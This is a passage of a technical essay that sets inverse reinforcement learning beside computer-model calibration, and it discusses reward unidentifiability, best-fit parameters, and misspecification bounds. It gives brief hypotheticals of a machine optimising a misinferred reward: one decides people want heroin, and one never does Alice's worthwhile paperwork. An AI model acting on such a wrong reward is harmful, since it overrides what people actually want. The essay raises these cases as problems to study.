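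One of the paper's authors replied that a reasonable pair yields both the policy and a measure of bias in every state, so it must be at least about as complex as the shortest program that outputs both. Unless the biases can be derived from the policy by some simple calculation, the pair must be more complex than the policy alone. The critic answered that this assumes its conclusion, since the biases would be easy to read off if the shortest program for the policy already contained them. The author accepted that this was possible but thought it needed to be shown, and took the lack of any simple derivation so far as evidence against it.

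The critic seems to be right that the conjecture remains open. The author's reply moves the question from the complexity of the pair to the complexity of the biases given the policy, which is clearer but no easier to measure. A brain also may not contain a separate planner and reward. Another participant said they would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. The critic also ended up doubting that Occam's razor was sufficient, partly because a better theory of the brain might divide it into many parts, and people would then argue about which of them a machine should serve.

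### Laws and initial conditions

The critic's broader objection was that the same reasoning would apply to physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe by a set of laws and an initial condition, just as the observer explains a policy by a planner and a reward. Physics has degenerate explanations too. In one, the universe starts as an empty void, and a law states that the whole of history then happens. In another, the initial condition is the whole of history, and the laws do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest program for history. The true laws are complicated, and physicists are still looking for them after centuries, yet most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them.

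The author answered that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run, and that they could do so with unlimited data and computing power. An observer with the same resources could predict everything the man does but would still have to decide what he wants. The critic replied that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, because they want to know what would have happened if things had started differently.

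This reply has some force, but a wrong choice matters less in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make identical predictions, so no observation will ever change their relative probability, but it also makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but a machine built to help that person has to use the right one. A reader of the post gave the example of a machine that concludes that people want heroin and that most of them are making a mistake by never trying it.

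### The sign of the reward

Even if the critic is right and the reasonable pair is the simplest, Proposition 8 still puts its reversal within c bits of it.

The same limit applies to the observer's final belief about the reward. If a planner is compatible with a reward function R, its negative is compatible with −R. These two planner-reward pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits, so the total probabilities of R and −R, summed over all planners, differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. If c were 5, the odds between loving and hating betting could never exceed 32 to 1 in either direction, and no further observation of the man would change them.

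The reversed explanation, in which the planner minimises the negative of what the man wants, doesn't need a longer program than the original. Its program can list a score of −1 for going in instead of 1 and choose the lowest score instead of the highest, and in most languages these take the same number of symbols. If one version is shorter, the reason is likely to be a detail of the language, such as having a built-in command for finding a maximum but not a minimum. This weakens the case for relying on odds of 32 to 1. It also answers the critic, who argued that a search for the simplest theory would reject an unnecessary twist because the twist makes the theory slightly longer. The reversed explanation looks like such a twist only because we started with the other description.

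If each reward function R and its opposite, −R, were equally likely, any policy would lose under −R whatever it gained under R. Every policy would then have an expected value of zero, and a machine built to help the man would have no basis for choosing among them. Uneven odds would provide a basis, but it would come from the programming language.

The engineer rarely faces a tie like this. Her smoothness prior makes two efficiencies equally plausible only if the discrepancies they require have exactly the same native norm, and for the machine the norm has a single minimum. But the prior favors the efficiency at that minimum because of the shape of the discrepancy it leaves, which has no necessary connection with how much work the machine loses to friction. She can see some of the prior's influence, because the estimate moves when she changes the correlation length. Similarly, if the observer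 changed the programming language in which he measures simplicity, he might find that the man's apparent desires had changed sign.

Simplicity is still useful for comparing some explanations of behaviour. The critic gave the example of a person who says he wants to help the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. We could explain each behaviour by a separate mistake, or suppose that he mainly wants other people to think him generous. Most of us would find the second explanation more convincing, and a simplicity prior would also favour it. But both explanations assume that people usually try to get what they want. Without that assumption, someone could explain the same behaviour just as briefly by saying that the man wants to look selfish and is very bad at it.

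## Taking the best-fitting value as the target

The engineer's estimate of efficiency under a smoothness prior depends on her covariance function, and a simplicity prior gives the observer no better grounds for the reward he infers than for its opposite. Both could ask an easier question. The engineer could look for the efficiency that brings the ideal formula closest to the machine's real output, rather than for the machine's true efficiency. Unlimited readings would determine that output exactly, and therefore the best-fitting efficiency too. The observer could likewise look for the reward that best fits the man's behaviour.

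### Physical and tuning parameters

Whether it is enough to find the best-fitting value depends on how the analyst will use it. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) distinguishes analysts who want a parameter's true physical value from those who want to predict future measurements or make a decision.

Tuo and Wu use the example of resistance spot welding, in which an electric current melts two sheets of metal together where they touch. The contact resistance there is a physical parameter. Nobody can measure it during the experiment, but it has a value whether or not anyone simulates the weld. One way to tell a physical parameter from a tuning parameter is to imagine a better simulator. If the engineer added the correct friction term to her formula, a physical efficiency would still be 0.65, whereas she could reset a tuning parameter to whatever suited the new formula.

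Li and Xiong call the best-fit value a "perfect" definition for a tuning parameter, but warn that it may be far from the true value of a physical parameter. *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration* (2017) says that the original Kennedy–O'Hagan paper gave no mathematical definition of the best parameter value. The documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package for building emulators, treats the best-fitting input like a parameter in a statistical model, and adds that this agrees with reading it as a true property of the system only in certain situations.

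### The L₂ projection

Tuo and Wu supply the missing definition. Their L₂ projection, θ\*, is the value of θ that minimises

∫ [r(x) − f(x, θ)]² dx

over the range of inputs. For the machine, f(x, θ) = θx, and setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

θ\* = ∫ x r(x) dx / ∫ x² dx.

For efforts from 0 to 4, the numerator is 12.07 and the denominator is 21.33, so θ\* is 0.566, while the true efficiency is 0.65. Tuo and Wu justify the definition by its use in prediction. If someone picks an effort at random between 0 and 4 and predicts the work from the ideal formula alone, an efficiency of 0.566 gives the smallest average squared error.

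The engineer doesn't know r(x) between her readings, so she can't compute these integrals directly. Tuo and Wu's method, L₂ calibration, draws a smooth curve through the readings without using the simulator, then picks the θ that brings the simulator closest to that curve. Suppose she takes noiseless readings at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and repeats the last one until she has nine readings at an effort of 4. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared misfit at the readings, gives 0.545 because it counts the misfit at an effort of 4 nine times. L₂ calibration gives 0.566 however often she repeats a reading, because the repeats don't change the smooth curve through the four points.

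Tuo and Wu prove that the L₂ estimate converges to θ\* as the readings fill the range, provided θ\* is unique and isn't at the edge of the permitted values. If the covariance function behind the smooth curve has four continuous derivatives, halving the largest gap between readings divides their error bound by four, or by sixteen if the real output is smooth enough. Least squares also converges when the readings spread evenly over the range, but more slowly.

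The engineer still has to choose the range, and the projection depends on it. For efforts from 0 to 1 the projection is 0.627, and for efforts from 0 to 0.1 it is 0.648. As the range shrinks towards zero effort, the projection approaches the slope of the real curve there, which is the true efficiency. She can't use this in practice, because at such low efforts the noise is larger than the work the machine does. With the noise used earlier, 91 readings spread between 0 and 0.1 would give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.45. And she would pick that range only if she already knew that friction vanishes at zero effort.

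### A discrepancy that cannot imitate the simulator

L₂ calibration gives a single value, without a posterior distribution. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) keeps the Bayesian analysis and changes the prior on δ. He assumes that the parameter minimises some loss (a measure of the distance between the simulator and reality) and points out that this restricts the discrepancy.

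At the best-fit efficiency, a small change in θ can't reduce the squared error. For the machine this means that

∫ x δ(x) dx = 0.

At 0.566, the ideal formula gives 0.05 too little work at an effort of 1 and 0.10 too much at an effort of 4. Weighted by effort, the shortfalls and excesses over the whole range cancel out. The weight x is the rate at which the simulator's output changes with θ. For any simulator, Plumlee proves, the discrepancy left by the best-fit value is orthogonal to this gradient, meaning that their product integrates to zero. (His proof assumes that the best-fit value isn't at the edge of the permitted range.)

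The ordinary Gaussian process prior ignores this condition and spreads its probability over curves that no best-fit value could leave behind. Plumlee starts with any covariance function k and removes the offending part. For the machine, the new covariance is

k(x, x′) − h(x)h(x′)/H,

where h(x) = ∫ u k(x, u) du, and H is the integral of x h(x). Every curve drawn from the new prior satisfies the orthogonality condition.

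This prior removes the confounding. Two pairs fit the machine equally well only if (θ − θ′)x = δ′(x) − δ(x) at every effort. Multiplying both sides by x and integrating from 0 to 4 gives 21.33(θ − θ′) on the left and zero on the right, because both discrepancies are orthogonal to x. So θ and θ′ must be equal.

However, the prior also excludes the right answer for an engineer who wants the physical efficiency. The real friction curve is negative at every effort above zero, and its product with x integrates to −1.79, so Plumlee's prior gives that curve zero probability. With unlimited readings, the engineer would become certain that the efficiency is 0.566. That value correctly answers Plumlee's question, but as an estimate of the physical efficiency it is as wrong as the one she would get by leaving δ out.

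### Gravity at 6

Plumlee illustrates the difference with a falling ball. The ball starts at a height of 8, moving downwards at a speed of 1. Gravity accelerates it at 10, and air resistance slows it. The simulator leaves out air resistance, so it gives the height at time x as 8 + v₀x − gx²/2, where the starting velocity v₀ and gravity g are unknown.

A velocity of −1.5 and a gravity of 6 fit the ball's path from time 0 to time 1 much better than the true values of −1 and 10. At time 1 the ball's actual height is 3.52. The simulator gives 3.50 with the fitted values and 2.00 with the true ones. Air resistance and weaker gravity both make the ball pick up speed more slowly, so the low fitted gravity compensates for the air resistance missing from the simulator.

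When Plumlee reduced the measurement noise in this example, the simulated paths drawn from his posterior closed in on the real path, while those from the Kennedy–O'Hagan prior stayed widely spread. His method is clearly better for making the simulator track the ball through the air. But if somebody used the fitted values to predict the same fall in a vacuum, the predicted height at time 1 would still be 3.50, when the ball would actually be at 2.00. The prediction would be wrong because the fitted gravity includes a correction for air resistance, and there is none in a vacuum.

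Plumlee knows that some parameters have a physical meaning but makes no use of the distinction. He defines the value of any parameter by the real system, the simulator and the chosen loss. He leaves the choice of loss to the user, and it can change the value considerably. In another of his examples, the simulator is again a straight line θx, and the real curve is 4x + x sin 5x for x from 0 to 1. The best-fitting value of θ is about 3.6 if the loss counts only errors in the output, and about 3.2 if it also counts errors in the slope. The slope of the real curve at zero, which would correspond to the machine's efficiency, is 4.

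### A compromise between the two methods

*General Bayesian L^{2} calibration of mathematical models* points out that the orthogonal prior's condition can also hold at a local minimum, a value that fits better than its neighbours but not best overall. This can't happen with the machine, whose squared error is a parabola in θ, but it can with more complicated simulators.

In *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, Gu and Wang (2017) begin with an example of how little information correlated readings can provide. The simulator predicts a constant, θ, and the true constant is 0. They drew 200 readings at points between 0 and 1 from a Gaussian process with a correlation length of 1, and compared θ = 0 with θ = 1. On average, the log-likelihood was only 0.93 higher at the true value. The difference would have been 1 with two independent readings and 100 with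 200 independent readings.

They also object to L₂ calibration because it doesn't model the remaining error or give any uncertainty for the parameter. They want the simulator to predict well together with its discrepancy, and reasonably well alone. Their scaled Gaussian process therefore adds a second prior, on the total squared size of the discrepancy, which can favour discrepancy curves that stay close to zero.

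In the machine example, with unlimited readings and a scale of 0.5, the ordinary prior gave an efficiency of 0.549 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Suppose the engineer also multiplies each curve's prior density by a factor that falls exponentially with the integral of the curve's square. A penalty that halves the standard deviation to 0.06 moves the estimate to 0.562, and stronger penalties move it closer to 0.566. These estimates are between the two methods' targets, and the true efficiency of 0.65 is outside that range.

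### Predicting inside and outside the data

An engineer who only wants to predict the machine's output within the range of her readings hardly needs any of these repairs. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, prove that the original model's predictions converge to the real output as readings fill the range. If θ is too low, the estimated discrepancies are correspondingly high, so adding them to the simulator's output gives nearly the right prediction. The proof bounds the error for all permitted values of θ at once, so the convergence doesn't depend on which value the analysis settles on. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan likewise found that predictions for the simple machine were correct within the range of the data.

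Outside that range, no reading determines the sum. The next table gives the predicted work in both cases, at several efficiencies, for an engineer with noiseless readings at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4. It uses the exponential correlation function from before, with a correlation length of 2.

| Efficiency θ | Predicted work at effort 1.5 | Predicted work at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.873 | 0.80 |
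| 0.45 | 0.894 | 2.83 |
| 0.566 (best fit) | 0.899 | 3.36 |
| 0.65 (true) | 0.903 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 0.919 | 5.33 |
| Real output | 0.907 | 3.00 |

At an effort of 1.5, even the absurd efficiency of 0 gives a prediction within 4% of the real output. At an effort of 6, the prediction depends almost entirely on θ. Even the true efficiency gives a wrong prediction there, because the prior pulls the discrepancy back towards zero beyond the last reading, while the real friction keeps growing.

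If the engineer had unlimited readings between 0.1 and 4 and fixed the scale at 0.5, her 95% interval for the work at an effort of 6 would run from 1.9 to 4.7. That interval contains the real output but is too wide to be very useful. If she instead estimated the scale from 91 noiseless readings, she would predict 3.28 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the real output would be about fifteen standard deviations away.

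If she uses the ideal formula alone, the best-fit efficiency extrapolates better than the true one. At an effort of 6, where the correct answer is 3.00, the best-fit efficiency gives 3.40 and the true efficiency gives 3.90. Once she has the right formula for friction, the true efficiency does better. It gives exactly 3.00, while the best-fit value of 0.566 gives 2.61 because it counts part of the friction twice. A best-fit value suits the imperfect simulator it was fitted with, so someone who improves the simulator has to fit the value again.

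Li and Xiong (2026) reach the same conclusion about the L₂ projection and related targets in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. They write that defining the parameter this way doesn't guarantee recovering the physical value or extrapolating reliably. Their own method makes an assumption about the error's average size.

### The reward that fits best

The observer can also assume a planner, usually a noisily rational one, and look for the reward that brings the planner's behaviour closest to what he observed. Most inverse reinforcement learning already does this, whether or not its users say so. *General Bayesian L^{2} calibration of mathematical models* explains that when no parameter value makes a model correct, the ordinary Bayesian posterior estimates the value that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts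 the data, on average, than the true distribution would. The observer's posterior therefore estimates the reward that fits best by Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than by L₂ distance.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans show what this reward can look like. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or relax, and she puts the work off until the last day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting only leaves her slightly worse off. Steinhardt and Evans ran an inference that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she did the work, the inference explained the whole sequence by a high level of noise, and its estimate of what the task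 was worth to her returned roughly to where it had started. A second inference, which allowed for people who discount the future too steeply, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

In a smaller invented version, Alice can do an hour of paperwork each morning. It takes 1 unit of effort at once and brings a benefit of 1.5 later, so each hour is worth 0.5 to her overall. But whenever she chooses, she counts everything that comes later at half its value, so in the morning the hour feels like 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. If she works with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4v)), where v is how much better working feels than not working, she does the paperwork on 27% of mornings.

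The observer knows the effort and the amount of noise, but he wrongly assumes that she weighs present and future equally. He looks for the benefit that would make a noisily rational person work on 27% of mornings and estimates it at 0.75. This value fits her behavior perfectly, and each further morning he observes makes him more certain of it. He concludes that the paperwork isn't worth the effort to her, mistaking her habit of undervaluing the future for a wish to avoid the work.

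Suppose Alice instead decides the evening before. The effort and the benefit are now both in the future, so she halves both, and working feels like +0.25. She chooses to work 73% of the time, while the observer's fitted reward predicts 27%. If he had watched her evening decisions from the start, he would have fitted a different reward.

| Decisions observed | How often she chooses to work | Best-fit benefit | What the observer concludes |
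|---|---|---|---|
| All in the morning | 27% | 0.75 | Not worth the effort |
| Half and half | 50% | 1.00 | She is indifferent |
| All the evening before | 73% | 1.25 | Worth the effort |

The true benefit is 1.5 in every row, but the best-fit reward depends on which situations the observer watched, just as the best-fit efficiency depends on the range of efforts.

### Copying a person and acting on her behalf

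A benefit of 0.75 is a good answer for some purposes. A machine that only has to predict or imitate Alice's mornings can combine the fitted reward with the assumed planner and reproduce her 27% exactly. The errors in the reward and the planner cancel out, as a low efficiency and a high discrepancy do at an effort of 1.5.

A machine that acts on the fitted reward drops the assumed planner and does whatever scores highest. Suppose it decides each morning whether the paperwork gets done. The fitted reward puts the benefit at 0.75 and the effort at 1, so the machine never does any, and Alice gains nothing. Copying her would have gained her 0.13 a day on average, tossing a coin (the safe choice under the earlier regret bound) 0.25, and the best policy 0.5. The machine has no bias towards the present, so using her fitted reward is like using the fitted gravity in a vacuum.

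Optimising works better than copying if the observer is right that Alice weighs the future correctly and makes only random errors. She would then work on 88% of mornings, and the observer would fit a benefit of 1.5. A machine that copied her would gain her 0.44 a day, while one that maximised the fitted reward would gain her 0.5. This advantage depends on her errors being as random as the observer assumed.

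A good fit also doesn't show that the reward is nearly right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could in principle be right every time, but small mistakes about how the person pursues it might bring it below 99%. The observer would then prefer the model with the wrong reward.

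They consider the objection that real behaviour has more detail. The way someone studies, for instance, might show that the studying serves a goal, so the right model would predict better after all. They reply that a model closer to the underlying mechanism doesn't always predict better. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, but models built on such trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated language as a sequence. This shows that the objection can fail, but not that it usually does.

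Copying also has limits. Steinhardt and Evans note that a person and a machine often face different tasks and can take different actions, as with a 1930s driver and a self-driving car. A machine in a new situation may have no behaviour to copy, but the best-fit reward is least reliable there, just as the best-fit efficiency is least reliable at an effort of 6.

The computation carries over easily from calibration to behaviour. The observer needs an assumed planner, a limited family of rewards, a choice of situations and a measure of misfit. If one reward in the family fits better than all the others, the observer will find it with unlimited data from those situations. The best fit may not be unique if the observer allows any reward at all, because several may fit perfectly.

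The justification carries over only if the best-fit reward is what he wants. That reward is enough to forecast what Alice does in the mornings, because it is then a tuning parameter. To help her, he needs something more like a physical parameter, a value that stays the same when he corrects his model of how she plans. If there is no such value, and what people want is simply whatever best explains their choices, then in the evening Alice wants to do the paperwork and the next morning she wants to avoid it. A machine that has to decide whether the paperwork gets done must still choose between those wants.

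## Assuming a form or a size for the error

The best-fitting value doesn't help an engineer who wants the machine's true efficiency, or an observer who wants to know whether Alice's paperwork is worth the effort. Both need information about the error that isn't in their data. They may know the error's form, for instance that friction grows with effort or that people undervalue the future, or they may know only that the error is small.

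### Four facts about friction

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan recovered the true efficiency of the simple machine only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. O'Hagan lists in his talk what they added. They took the usual Gaussian process and kept only the curves that satisfy

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0,

where δ′ is the slope of δ.

At zero effort the machine does no work and the ideal formula predicts none, so δ(0) = 0. By O'Hagan's definition of efficiency, the ideal formula has the right slope at zero effort, so δ′(0) = 0. The two inequalities express a belief that friction wastes more work as the effort rises. The machine satisfies both, with δ′ about −0.03 at an effort of 0.5 and −0.09 at 1.5.

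The condition on the slope at zero matters most. Since r(x) = θx + δ(x), the slope of the real output is r′(x) = θ + δ′(x). Setting δ′(0) = 0 gives θ = r′(0), so only one efficiency is compatible with a given output curve. The inequalities alone imply that θ is greater than r′(0.5) = 0.62 and r′(1.5) = 0.56, but they set no upper limit.

O'Hagan gives the new posterior only as a plot, so the numbers below come from a separate calculation. It uses random discrepancy curves that start at zero with zero slope. The slope then drifts at random, and the curves' standard deviation reaches 0.5 at an effort of 4. The noise, range of efforts and flat prior on the efficiency are unchanged. The calculation leaves out the two inequalities, and including them would raise the estimates a little.

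| Number of readings | Earlier prior | With δ(0) = 0 and δ′(0) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.55 (0.13) | 0.59 (0.10) |
| 91 | 0.55 (0.12) | 0.62 (0.08) |
| Unlimited | 0.55 (0.12) | 0.65 (0.02) |

The estimate now moves towards the true value as readings accumulate, but slowly. Eight times as many readings cut the standard deviation by only a quarter, because the engineer has to infer the slope at zero from noisy readings at higher efforts. The new curves are also smoother than the old ones, but that would not have been enough without setting the starting slope of δ to exactly zero. If that slope had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the standard deviation of the efficiency could never fall below 0.1.

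The engineer can estimate the efficiency from what happens at low effort, but to predict the work at an effort of 6 she has to know how friction behaves at high effort. O'Hagan warns that extrapolation needs "even better prior knowledge" than estimating the parameter does. With unlimited readings up to an effort of 4, the calculation predicts 3.07 at an effort of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the real output is 3.00. This is close, but the engineer would get the same answer without the two conditions at zero, because the prediction extends the output curve beyond 4 at the slope it has there.

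Nuclear TALENT notes that knowledge about a theory as exact as δ′(0) = 0 is often difficult to specify, and builds a prior from a qualitative idea of where the theory holds. In Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a ball falls from a 60-metre tower, and its height, velocity and acceleration are measured during the first second. Air resistance grows with the square of the speed, so a theory without it is nearly exact just after the release and gets worse as the ball speeds up. To estimate gravity reliably, the analyst needs a discrepancy prior that reflects this, such as one whose scale grows with time.

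### Naming the bias

An observer can also assume a form for a person's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences and particular planning biases at the same time. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, where a person might value a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its full worth. A one-day delay then halves the value of a reward due today, but reduces the value of one due in ten days by only a twelfth. Evans and his colleagues also studied people who act on false beliefs. In both cases the planner has a formula with a few unknown numbers, and the observer infers those numbers along with the reward.

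Alice shows what fixes the split between the two. She chose to do her paperwork 27% of the time when she decided in the morning, and 73% of the time when she decided the evening before. The observer knows that the effort is 1 and how random her choices are, so he can work out that doing the paperwork feels like −0.25 in the morning and +0.25 in the evening. Suppose he doesn't know the benefit, B, or the weight, w, that she gives to anything in the future. His model then gives

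wB − 1 = −0.25 and w(B − 1) = 0.25.

The only solution is the correct one, w = 0.5 and B = 1.5. If he had watched only the mornings, he would have known only that wB = 0.75, which is consistent with a benefit of 0.75 and no bias (w = 1), or a benefit of 3 and w = 0.25. He can use the evenings to determine w and B separately because he assumes that both stay the same all day and that nothing else differs between the two decisions.

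He could have assumed a different bias. Perhaps Alice weighs the future correctly, but in the evening she expects the next day's paperwork to take half the effort it really takes.

| | Undervalues the future | Underestimates the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the future | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effort she expects, evening before | 1 | 0.5 |
| Benefit | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| How working feels, morning | −0.25 | −0.25 |
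| How working feels, evening before | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| What an hour is really worth to her | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Both models fit all her choices exactly, but a machine that accepted the left-hand model would make sure the paperwork got done, and one that accepted the right-hand model would make sure it didn't. More behaviour can separate the two. If somebody offered Alice an extra benefit of 0.5, the left-hand model predicts that she would agree to work on 88% of evenings, and the right-hand model predicts 95%. But this comparison is possible only because the observer has ruled out all other planners. If neither prediction came true, he would need a third bias.

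The engineer who assumed that friction grows with the square of the effort ran a similar risk, but the candidate forms for friction usually give efficiencies with the same sign.

### A small error in the simulator

An engineer who knows nothing about the shape of the friction curve may still have reason to believe that friction is small. To see how much this helps, substitute r(x) = θx + δ(x) into the formula for the best-fit efficiency θ\*. The result is

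θ\* − θ = ∫ x δ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx.

Write ‖g‖ for the square root of the integral of g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

|θ\* − θ| ≤ ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖.

For the machine at efforts from 0 to 4, ‖δ‖ is 0.399 and ‖x‖ is 4.62, so the best-fit efficiency differs from the true one by at most 0.086. The actual difference is 0.084, close to the bound, because the friction curve over that range is nearly a straight line through the origin, and an error with that shape shifts the best-fit efficiency more than any other error of the same size.

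In practice she would have to supply the size of the error herself. Suppose she is confident that the typical error over this range is no more than 0.25 units of work, so ‖δ‖ is at most 0.5. The true efficiency then lies within 0.11 of 0.566, or between 0.46 and 0.67. More readings won't narrow this interval, but a better simulator will, because halving the discrepancy halves the bound.

A similar bound holds for other simulators if the output is sensitive enough to the parameter. Suppose changing θ by any amount t changes the output by at least mt, in the same norm. The simulator's output at the true value is a distance ‖δ‖ from reality, and its output at the best-fit value is no further away. The two outputs are therefore at most 2‖δ‖ apart, and the two parameter values at most 2‖δ‖/m apart. If very different settings give nearly the same output, as O'Hagan says often happens in large simulators,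 m is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

### A small error in the model of a person

The corresponding hope for the observer is that a nearly correct model of how Alice plans will give him a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it will, under certain conditions. They describe the reward by a list of parameters. To measure the error in the assumed model, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the model's policy at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound is

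expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of a choice curves by at least c everywhere as the reward parameters change.

With unlimited data the proof is short. The best-fit reward predicts the person's behaviour at least as well as the true reward does, and the improvement can't exceed the divergence at the true reward. Because of the bend, a true reward at distance t from the best fit predicts worse by at least ct²/2, so ct²/2 is at most that divergence.

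Suppose Alice has only a mild bias and gives the future a weight of 0.9. She does the paperwork on 80% of mornings, while a model without the bias predicts 88% at the true benefit of 1.5. The divergence is 0.025, and c is 1.68 for benefits between 0.5 and 1.5. The bound limits the error in the observer's estimate to 0.17. He estimates 1.35, an error of 0.15. But if her weight is 0.5, as before, the bound grows to 1.1, which allows almost any estimate in the range. The actual error is then 0.75, enough to reverse his conclusion about whether the paperwork is worth doing.

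Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for some familiar biases. If the person discounts the future by a factor γ\* per step and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)].

This bound is proportional to the observer's mistake, but the constant can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound is 40. The observer's model could assign a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ to something the person always does and still satisfy the bound. A similar bound applies to people who misjudge the effects of their actions.

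Their experiments are more encouraging than these constants. Some used small grid worlds, where simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future. Another used *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position. Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this human policy, the error in the inferred position fell. This supports further work on models of human behaviour, but the problem was easier than usual because the reward had only one unknown number and each improved model already had the correct human policy mixed in. Skalse and Abate cite a separate study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which also found that reducing the error in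 the behavioural model reduced large errors in the reward.

Without log-concavity, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, if actions can vary continuously, any observed actions could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is far from the inferred one. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person prefers high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. Suppose the observer sees a single action of 0.9 and infers a θ near 1. The true θ could be below 0.001 if the person is also attracted to numbers extremely close to 0.9, a billion times more strongly than the model allows. If the range of attractive numbers is narrow enough, this attraction hardly changes the policy as a whole. Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely, because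 the bias has to fall exactly on the action the observer saw.

### Rewards that leave no trace in behaviour

Other results suggest that the problem can arise without such an unlucky coincidence. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the assumed planner still allow the observer to infer a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. For the noisily rational model, the person can make mistakes of any size, as long as the best action in each state remains the most common one and no action has a probability of zero. Alice meets this condition with a weight of 0.9, since she usually does the paperwork, but with a weight of 0.5 she fails it in the morning.

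If the observer wants a reward that ranks all policies correctly, not just the best, the noisily rational model tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong estimate of how noisy the person is. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error.

These results treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that a model is safe against small changes in the observed policy exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. This condition corresponds to the engineer's requirement that the output be sensitive to the parameter.

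No continuous behavioural model meets this condition, including the noisily rational one. Suppose an hour of paperwork is worth either +0.01 or −0.01 to Alice, and she has no bias. She would do the paperwork 51% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. The two policies are almost the same, but the two rewards rank them in opposite orders, so the distance between the rewards is 1.

This result is also less alarming than it sounds, because in this example Alice loses at most 0.01 an hour if the observer confuses the two rewards. The scale depends only on how a reward ranks policies, not on the reward's size, so a reversal between two nearly equal options counts as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate have a good reason to ignore size. Under the ordinary distance between parameters, which Hong and colleagues use, a reward and its double can be far apart although the same actions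 are best under both, and two opposite rewards can be close together if both are small.

Their result on discounting is more serious. Suppose a person values next year's rewards at 0.90 of this year's, and her reward function includes a loss of 90m now followed by a gain of 100m next year. For her the two cancel out whatever m is, so m can't be inferred from her behaviour. But anyone who evaluates the same reward with a factor of 0.91 gets a net value of m, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who has the discount factor even slightly wrong can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference. They prove the same for errors about what each action leads to. They also note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

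Hong and colleagues' bound on discounting shrinks to zero as the mistake shrinks. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result, because the two make different assumptions about the reward. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which fails if behaviour doesn't depend on m, because the log-probability of the behaviour is then flat in that direction. Skalse and Abate call the condition "rather opaque", but here it clearly excludes any part of a reward that doesn't affect behaviour. An observer who limits the reward to one unknown benefit may satisfy the condition and may then trust a nearly correct model, but an observer who allows any reward function can't. Skalse and Abate similarly say that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

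### Whether anyone could check the assumption

The engineer can test most of what she assumes about friction. She can measure the heat it gives off, or take the machine apart and study the bearings. If the losses turned out to shrink between efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, she would have to drop the inequalities.

In practice the assumptions often have weaker support. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of expert assessment recommends using an expert's subjective beliefs about the discrepancy when there are too few observations to estimate it. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of why analysts include a discrepancy denies that it has a "true" value and treats it as a tool for representing a very complicated difference. This view seems right for a climate model whose parameters have no agreed physical meaning, but it is less convincing for the machine, where the definition of efficiency fixes the discrepancy at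 every effort. That definition is a choice, though, and δ′(0) = 0 holds only because O'Hagan counts a wasteful drive belt as part of the machine.

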